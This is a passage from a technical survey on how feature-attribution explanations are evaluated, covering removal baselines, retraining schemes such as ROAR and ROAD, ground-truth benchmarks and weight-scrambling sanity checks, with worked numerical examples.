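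The example shows both assumptions. First, the class of models must allow the score to bend between the baseline and the input, as piecewise linear functions and neural networks do. If every candidate model were a straight line, an attribution of 0.5 over $5,000 would give the exact slope. Second, the comparison with the baseline must extend beyond the neighbourhood in question.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP is uninformative about most models. It also does not show that completeness and linearity conflict, since SHAP satisfies both. Local Additive Feature Attribution describes the theorem as proving that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim. The theorem does imply that passing the completeness test gives no assurance about local questions, including some that people most want answered, such as what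 to change to get a loan.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In this example, one run at $6,000 distinguishes model A from model B. This works well when the question involves few changes, but it takes a lot of computation when the question covers many combinations of features. The gradient also distinguishes the two models, since it is positive under A and negative under B. The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete, but the gradient describes only very small changes.

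*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that the theorem relies on complicated functions, and proves that attributions fail even on very simple ones if a single group of features is correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof for features that carry overlapping information. For example, two equally accurate models may differ in whether they rely on salary or savings. A faithful ranking of these features must differ between the models, so using the same ranking for both means either being wrong about one model or leaving the two features unranked.

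Sum-of-Parts also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. If salary and savings form one group called "money", removing money lowers the approval score by 0.6, removing the record lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. Attributing 0.6 to money and 0.2 to the record predicts all three drops exactly, and Shapley and leave-one-out values now agree. However, the explanation no longer describes what happens if the applicant loses only her salary. Grouping also doesn't help with the applicant with $5,000, because the difficulty there comes from the nonlinear effect of a single feature.

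## Removed features, unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Setting a feature to 0 works for the loan formula, but a pixel cannot be removed from a photograph without putting something in its place. The evaluator therefore replaces it with a baseline, such as black or the average colour. Replacing enough pixels produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the model was not trained to respond to such pictures. Its score may then fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the removed pixels hardly mattered.

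Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The network ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.68% of ordinary test photographs from the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But the same kind of network, trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so the original network failed mainly because such photographs were unfamiliar.

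Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but reject this account of why. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear when the model is fixed. The evaluator replaced some features, and this model responds to the replacement that way. Training on such inputs would change the response, but only by producing a different model.

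Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the model's response depends heavily on the random starting values of its parameters and on the designer's settings. Suppose a language model learns to rate the sentiment of single words, and a special mask symbol replaces a removed word. Every masked input is then the same lone symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Each word's importance equals its own score minus the symbol's score, which is largely an accident of those starting values and settings.

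### Choosing a baseline

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using baselines that included black, average colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. A developer could therefore choose a baseline that favours a particular method.

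This can happen even with a simple model. Suppose a linear score adds 0.02 for each year in the applicant's current job and 0.1 for each guarantor, and an applicant has ten years and one guarantor. Setting the years to zero changes the score by 0.2 and setting the guarantors to zero changes it by 0.1, so the job matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by an average of 0.01 for the job and 0.05 for the guarantor, so the guarantor matters more. Zero filling tests the weight multiplied by the feature's value, while added noise tests the weight alone. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, zero filling favours methods such as Integrated Gradients, and uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

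A good baseline should remove information while keeping the input familiar to the model, but these aims conflict. A black patch hides everything beneath it but looks unnatural. A blurred patch looks more natural but preserves rough shapes and colours. Software that generates a realistic replacement may put back what the evaluator wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues measured both qualities and found that no existing baseline, including generated filling, did well on both. Even when an image consisted entirely of baseline, the model usually predicted some class with confidence. They propose computing a filling for each model, an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the output. This reduces the conflict between the two aims but does not eliminate it.

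Insertion rankings changed much less across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images. The methods that score best on insertion may just be those that make the image look normal again soonest. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images that were still familiar.

For text, Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Using the mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Replacing a word's numerical code with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask symbol. Averaging the model's predictions over words generated to fill the gaps was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. They attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, but generated words can also change a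 sentence's meaning, which may have contributed to the loss of accuracy with that method.

### High scores from artefacts

If an input's unfamiliarity alone can lower the model's score, an explanation can do well on deletion by highlighting the features whose masking disrupts the model most. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting metrics, and its completed example for deletion lists this as the metric's gaming risk.

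Unfamiliar inputs can distort these metrics even when nobody intends to cheat. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked pixels in ImageNet photographs. Masking random pixels initially lowered the score faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. Grad-CAM highlights compact regions, while random pixels are scattered. Masking scattered pixels removes little information, but it covers the picture in speckles that a fixed model has not learned to handle.

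To separate the effect of the pixels' location from that of their scatter, Wang and Wang took a pool of Grad-CAM's top pixels and masked a random selection from it. The score fell faster than with either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking, so both location and scatter contributed to the drop. Gradient methods, whose top pixels are also scattered, did best among the methods tested, and some of their lead may come from that scatter.

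A search program can exploit unfamiliar inputs more directly. Hase and colleagues tried random rationales for a language task and kept the best one for each input. The average sufficiency, for which lower is better, was −1.5 percentage points with ordinary models and 15.4 with models trained to handle masked text. They explain that it is easier to find words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion curve directly and reports that even black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. It adds that a good insertion score does not show that the model labels the altered image through the same internal computation as the original.

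### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, to make the altered inputs familiar:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, most important first, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

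They tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and training five models for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random selection or an edge detector, which ignores the model entirely. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random selection, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

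The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one the attribution explains. Suppose a bank's model uses only salary and repayment record, and almost everyone in the bank's records with an adequate salary also has adequate savings. A faithful attribution ranks salary first. ROAR deletes salary from every application and trains a new model, which uses savings instead and loses almost no accuracy, so the faithful attribution gets a poor score. An attribution that ranked savings first would score just as well, although the bank's model ignores savings.

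Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant features pose a problem. They recommend testing several removal levels, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which of the redundant features the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data raises the same issue. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly reduced accuracy. With ROAR, accuracy held until those 12 were gone, which they take as a success for retraining. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model fitted to such data can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. The loss of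 accuracy without retraining therefore at least partly reflected the model's real dependence on those 12 features.

ROAR thus measures how much information about the label remains in the data after removal. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise notes that deletion-style scores measure a particular model, while ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness metrics because it changes the model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) investigates why several attribution methods with strong theoretical support do poorly under retraining. It treats this conflict as a distortion in the evaluation and proposes a revised scheme, with variants that need less computation. Some conflict is to be expected in any case, because an attribution can describe one model accurately without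 finding every feature that another model could use.

### Clues in the shape of the mask

Retraining has another weakness, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a model that reports whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained model can still tell which side the object was on from the position of the removed area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

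To see how much a mask can give away on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reveals about B:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

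x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is what the image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the information leaked through the second.

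Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the missing pixels in a way that hides the mask. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 60 and the diagonal ones 90, the missing pixel is set to 70. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a model cannot learn to recognize the averages.

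Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and repeated the study on food photographs. When they filled removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the method rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first had a correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised this to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, so it tests the original model and takes about 1% of ROAR's computing time. Better agreement does not prove that the rankings are correct, and Rong and colleagues note that the two orders may legitimately measure different strengths.

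The shape of the mask can also affect the result without leaking the class. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph at random, neither of which used any information about a model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. A rectangle can hide a bird's entire head, whereas scattered gaps leave some of every part visible.

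Song and colleagues then blurred existing attributions before testing them. Blurring cannot add information about the model, according to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Yet two kinds of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78 of 81. The comparisons covered three image datasets, nine attribution or control maps and three removal levels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported a similar effect, in which smoothing its own attributions brought their ROAR results level with those of two smoother competitors.

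Retraining therefore reverses the bias. Scattered gaps strongly affect a fixed model, but a retrained model can compensate for them and loses the most accuracy when the gaps are compact. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the attributions alongside any ROAR score. They tested only images, and the bias may take other forms in text.

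### Training on masked inputs

Another solution is to train the model on masked inputs before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with the same label but with 50 to 95% of its words removed at random. Because the removal is random, the mask contains no clue to the label. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied a similar method to the language model RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

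The score applies to the model people use, because that model is itself trained this way. Its explanations often score worse than those of an ordinary model. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring the ordinary model on these grounds, because the ordinary model's better scores partly reflect accidental behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They also admit that masked training may not eliminate the influence of the random starting values.

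Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, leave the original model alone and fine-tune a copy, training it further on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features randomly removed. One copy serves for all explanation methods, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. The test then removes a random part of the explanation, limited so that the copy never faces more missing features than it did in training:

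share of the explanation removed = min(α, β × number of features / size of the explanation)

α is the share of the explanation's features that the evaluator would remove if there were no limit. With 100 features, β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, an explanation that names 40 features loses 10 of them instead of 20 because of the limit. The metric is the resulting drop in accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues tested the metric by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations and checking whether it ranked the noisier ones lower. The table gives the correlation between the resulting rankings and the expected order on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with signs adjusted so that 1 means a perfect match and −1 means the exact reverse. R-Fidelity, an earlier metric, also removes random parts of the explanation but does not fine-tune the model.

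| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR rated noisier explanations higher. Fine-tuning made a clear difference for Grad-CAM, but partial removal was enough for SmoothGrad-Squared. F-Fidelity was perfect for both methods on a second image dataset, and plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity on film reviews. The check assumes that the original explanation was good, because adding noise to a bad explanation may not make it worse.

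F-Fidelity also scores a copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original. Hase and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that used a separate model for evaluation. The copy is probably closer to the original than a model trained from scratch would be, because it starts from the original's parameters. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

| Procedure | Model that produces the score | Question it answers |
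|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a fixed baseline | The original | How does this model respond to this filling? |
| ROAR | New models for each explanation method | How much information about the label is left in the data? |
| ROAD | The original | How does this model respond when averages of nearby pixels fill the gaps? |
| Masked training | The model in use, trained on masked inputs | Which features does this model need when others are missing? |
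| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Which features does the copy need? |

Only someone who controls how the model is built can use masked training. An outside auditor of the bank's existing model has to test it as it is, but can at least repeat the test with several baselines to see whether the ranking of explanations stays the same.

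## Tests with an answer known in advance

Removal tests use the model's responses to infer what a good explanation should have contained. An evaluator who already has the correct explanation, or ground truth, can compare it directly with the one a method produces. The ground truth can come from artificial data and hand-built models, or from people who mark the important parts of real inputs. An evaluator can also scramble a model and check whether its explanations change, as they should.

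### Planting the answer in the data

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model. The features that determine the correct label may differ from those that influence a particular model's output.

A researcher who generates artificial data knows what determines the labels, but not what a model trained on them will use. Suppose the researcher invents loan applicants and approves everyone with an adequate salary or adequate savings. If every invented applicant with adequate savings also has an adequate salary, a model that uses only salary gets every label right. A faithful attribution for this model gives savings zero, but the researcher marks it wrong because the approval rule includes savings. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025)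 make a related objection to the artificial data in OpenXAI, where the ground truth holds for the most accurate possible model, which training may not produce. In the loan example, the problem arises even though the model is perfectly accurate.

One precaution is to design the data so that shortcuts don't help the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds follow the same distribution for every shape, so they cannot help a model tell the shapes apart. The paper therefore counts any attribution to the background as an error. This is reasonable for a very accurate model, but an uninformative background can still affect the predictions of an imperfect one.

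*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions about pictures for the same purpose. Each of its 10,000 computer-drawn scenes shows 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene with a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The ground truth is a mask covering that sphere's pixels. A different question about the same scene has a different mask, so an explanation cannot score well just by highlighting everything that stands out. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

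Two metrics compare the attribution with the mask:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the mask / attribution in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the mask's size

Suppose an image has ten patches and the object covers two of them, with attributions of 0.5 and 0.1. One background patch has 0.2, and the other seven share the remaining 0.2 evenly. The mass accuracy is 0.6. The two highest attributions are 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

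The table gives average results on simple questions that the network answered correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to what each unit contributed. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer and stretches the result to the size of the image.

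| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM matches the gradient on large objects, which suggests that its coarse grid explains much of its poor performance. The scores are best cases because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark itself, whereas someone explaining a real model has no mask to tune against. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black, the baseline its inventors chose.

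To check that the network used the object each question was about, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with colour questions only, since only the object itself shows its colour. The scores hardly changed. The mask may still be incomplete, because the network has to rule out the other objects to find the right one, so they influence the answer too. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a method examined the model, since a program that read the question and looked up the object would score 1.0 without using the network.

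### Measuring the answer on the model

Another way to close the gap between data and model is to measure how the model responds to each part of an input, using inputs whose parts can be removed cleanly. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can redraw any bird without its beak, showing the background where the beak was. They also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

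The ground-truth importance of a part is the drop in the species' score when that part disappears. The benchmark's correctness score compares the order of these drops with the order in the explanation:

correctness = 1/2 + 1/2 × the average rank correlation between attributed importance and actual drop

Unrelated orders score about 0.5 for correctness. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Correctness ranged from 0.24 to 0.79, excluding LIME, which they used only to mark parts as important or not. The best result, for RISE on a vision transformer, corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58. The methods were much better at finding which parts matter at all. They scored up to 0.97 for completeness, which in this benchmark means naming the relevant parts and leaving out irrelevant ones.

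Hesse and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low correctness. The methods may be unable to convey relative importance, or one number per part may be too simple to describe the network. The second matters because this ground truth is a set of leave-one-out values. As with faithfulness correlation on single removals, the loan applicant's leave-one-out values would score 1, the best possible, and her Shapley values would score 0, the worst.

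The benchmark also tests the assumption that networks ignore the background. Hesse and colleagues removed background objects one at a time and counted how often the species' score fell by less than 5%. This happened for at least 99% of the objects in every network but one, where it happened for 87%.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the same birds, to time series and to tables. They made each time series by tracing the bird's outline and recording each point's distance from the centre, so removing a wing from the picture changes a stretch of the series. The time-series model was often wrong about the species, but the test is still valid because the ground truth is the model's own response.

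A similarity score measured how closely each explanation matched the ground truth. The explanation and the ground truth are each scaled to add up to 1, and the score adds the smaller of their two values for each feature, so a perfect match gives 1. On silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On time series, the best method, RISE, scored 0.52. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients.

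The table result needs care because its ground truth is the change in output when a feature falls by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Suppose a model's score is 0.5 × a + 0.25 × b, and an input has a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Lowering a by a small step changes the score twice as much as lowering b by the same step, so the scaled ground truth is (2/3, 1/3), and the gradient matches it exactly. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the total contributions, 0.1 and 0.2, which scale to (1/3, 2/3). Its similarity is 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67, although it makes no mistake about this model. The test rewards methods that measure the effect of a small change, and Integrated Gradients measures each feature's total contribution instead.

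Results also depend on the comparison metric. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity (0.29) but the highest score (0.93) on a metric of whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones. LIME first divides the image into segments, which separated the bird from the empty background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that LIME found the bird without identifying which parts mattered.

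### Setting the weights by hand

Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand, to remove the remaining doubt about what the model computes. Each network has one known behaviour, as in unit tests, which programmers use to check one function at a time. One network adds up weighted features. In another, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a second feature, as age might change how much salary counts towards a credit score.

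Even when every weight is known, the correct attribution depends on a convention. One XAI-Units network models a drug that hides a fever, so that a temperature reading no longer affects the predicted risk. Suppose the temperature input is 3 and would normally add 3 to the score, but the drug is present and cancels it, so the score is 0. XAI-Units removes the drug first, which raises the score to 3, and then the temperature, which lowers it back to 0. This makes the ground truth +3 for the temperature and −3 for the drug. Removing them in the opposite order would leave the score at 0 throughout and give both an attribution of zero. Shapley values average the two orders and give +1.5 and −1.5.

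The convention also varies within the benchmark. For most of the networks, the ground truth is the change in the output when one feature is set to zero. For a network that computes "A or B", the ground truth splits the credit equally between the inputs that are true. For the loan applicant's salary and savings, the first rule would give the leave-one-out values and the second would give the Shapley values.

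Hand-set weights can also make a network unlike any that training would produce. Lee and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained on the same data. On the cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. In the hand-built network, cancellation switches off the unit the gradient would pass through. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units, so some signal gets through. Testing only on the hand-built network would have made the method look worse than it is in practice.

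The unit tests are most convincing when they catch a definite fault rather than a difference in convention. One network has features that raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. The attribution method DeepLIFT should give these features a value of zero, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, gave them large values, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalization step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to 0.

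One test for text uses a small language model trained to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the rare word "bumfuzzle" appears in the prompt. The metric compares the attribution on that word with the positive attribution on the rest of the prompt. One version of the model was trained so aggressively that its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 8%. On that version, the explanation method that removes words one at a time scored a perfect 1.00. The same method scored 0.08 on a version that still reacted to the word every time but kept its ability at mathematics, with about 51% accuracy. Five explanation methods ranked in the same order on both versions, though on the second the differences between them were small compared with the variation between prompts. A simplified model may therefore rank methods in the same order as a more realistic one even if the scores differ.

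Hesse and colleagues treat controlled tests of this kind as a supplement to tests on natural images. If a method cannot explain a network trained on cartoon birds, there is little reason to trust it on photographs, but a method that succeeds on the birds may still fail on images with textures, clutter and millions of possible shortcuts. Even in controlled tests, results depend on the network. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 for correctness on VGG16 and 0.55 on ResNet-50, both standard image networks.

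### Comparing explanations with human annotations

Real photographs and texts come without ground truth about the model, but many come with human annotations, such as a box around the animal or a highlighted phrase in a review. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three common ways to compare an explanation with them:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box, and reports the share of images in which it does.
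- Intersection over union (IoU) takes the top k pixels and divides the area they share with the annotation by the area that either one covers. If both cover 20 patches and share 10, the IoU is 10/30 = 0.33.
- Token F1 compares words. If a person marks four words and the explanation names two of them plus one other, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.57.

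All of these tests measure plausibility, because the annotation records where a person would look. They measure faithfulness only if the model relies on the same part of the image. Arras and colleagues note that image classifiers have failed to recognize cows on a beach and have reported sheep in an empty green landscape. If a classifier recognizes sheep by the grass, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass and so fails the pointing game.

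Lee and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They placed shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and trained two sets of networks. In the first set's training data, each object appeared equally often on every background. In the second set's data, some objects appeared mostly on particular backgrounds. DeepLIFT placed 94% of its attribution on the object for the first set of networks but only 52% for the second, even though accuracy rose from 86% to 93% because the background helped identify the object. The method was the same, so the lower figure probably reflects what the second set of networks had learned. An evaluator who did not know about the backgrounds would have concluded that DeepLIFT had got worse.

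A low score can be hard to interpret even when the background is useless. With balanced backgrounds, about 70% of the attribution fell on the object for vision transformers, compared with about 95% for the other type of network. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers respond more to the surroundings because they can combine distant patches freely. If so, the attributions may be accurate, but the overlap score is not enough to confirm it.

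IoU is also biased toward explanations that cover the whole object. If a model recognizes a bird by its head alone, and the head takes up 4 of the bird's 20 patches, a heatmap that marks exactly the head gets an IoU of 0.2. Arras and colleagues designed mass accuracy to avoid this bias, and the same heatmap would get a mass accuracy of 1.

A method can also score well without explaining anything. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. A result therefore means little unless the centre's score is reported with it. People's judgments have a similar weakness. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, observe that gradient-based methods naturally emphasize edges, which also attract people's attention. Such heatmaps tend to look right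 whether or not they reflect the model. The standard may also shift, since Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the raters' cultural background.

Annotations work better when the stated aim is plausibility. ProtoPNet, a type of network, explains its classifications by matching patches of a new image to patches from its training images. Hesse and colleagues reasoned that a match helps people only if both patches show the same kind of body part. Only 510 of 1,000 matches on their bird images met this condition, and about a quarter of the patches in the new images contained no bird part. An earlier study of ProtoPNet with human participants had found similar results, so the automatic check agreed with people in at least this case.

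Annotations can also test an attribution through its effect on training. Local Additive Feature Attribution describes work in which people marked irrelevant features and training penalized the model for large gradients on those features. The resulting models were accurate and relied less on known false clues. Suppressing the gradients changed the model's behaviour, which is evidence that the gradients carried information about what the model used.

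### Scrambling the weights or the labels

An evaluator who doesn't know the right explanation can still know that it should change when what the model has learned is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for heatmaps based on this idea.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. The cascading version starts at the layer nearest the output and works down, computing a new heatmap after each layer, until nothing the network learned is left. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. The label test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network until it has memorized over 95% of them. This network cannot have learned any real connection between images and labels. If a heatmap of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly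 assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, failed the weight test. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. On the label test, Guided Backprop's heatmaps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

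The results for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized many layers, and the rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. A black pixel with a value of 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always stays visible.

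A network with two input pixels shows both the fault in Guided Backprop and the effect of the similarity measure. Its lower layer has two units, which compute 5a + b and 4a + 2b, where a and b are the brightness of the two pixels. The trained network's score is the sum of the two units. Scrambling the top layer changes the score to the first unit minus three times the second.

| Network | Gradient for a and b | Guided Backprop for a and b |
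|---|---|---|
| Trained | 9 and 3 | 9 and 3 |
| Top layer scrambled | −7 and −5 | 5 and 1 |

Brightening pixel a now lowers the score, but Guided Backprop discards the negative signal and still gives a positive value. The gradient is correct in both networks, but a similarity measure that ignores signs does not detect the change, because a still has the larger absolute value. With signs included, the order reverses, since −5 is greater than −7. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the choice of correlation mattered on a newer type of image model as well. After scrambling, heatmaps were more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the values, than by rank correlation.

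The order in which layers are scrambled matters for the same reason. Both lower units give more weight to input a, so Guided Backprop ranks a first whatever the top weights are, provided at least one is positive. Its ranking therefore doesn't change in a cascade from the top until the bottom layer is scrambled, whereas starting from the bottom could reverse it in a single step. Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled each layer separately, with the others left intact, which shows which layers an explanation depends on. On their real networks, the Guided Backprop heatmaps barely changed in that test either.

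Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mostly to it. In that case the correct heatmaps are similar, and their similarity is not evidence of a flaw in the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may cause the same problem.

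Their revised test uses tasks for which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to name the digit. They also put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label. In every task, the Guided Backprop heatmaps differed clearly between trained and random networks and highlighted the relevant object, as did the gradient heatmaps.

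This shows that Guided Backprop's heatmaps can depend on the model, but the original finding that they barely changed on standard photographs still stands. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their own heatmaps largely by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. More broadly, Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad. Passing it rules out only explanations that ignore the model. A method that used the weights just to seed a random number generator, and then output noise, would change completely after any scrambling and get the best possible result.

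The results also conflict with those from planted answers:

| Method | Weight scrambling (2018) | CLEVR-XAI mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | 0.09 |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | 0.58 |

Arras and colleagues, who point out the conflict, suspect that scrambling changes the network too much from the one people use and introduces artefacts. The treatment of signs may also contribute. Their masks record only location, so they convert all attributions to positive numbers before scoring. Suppose a mask covers pixel a in the two-pixel network with the scrambled top layer. Guided Backprop has a mass accuracy of 5/6 (0.83), while the gradient, with its signs removed, has 7/12 (0.58). Guided Backprop has the higher accuracy, although only the gradient shows that brightening the pixel lowers the network's score.

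## Stability and consistency

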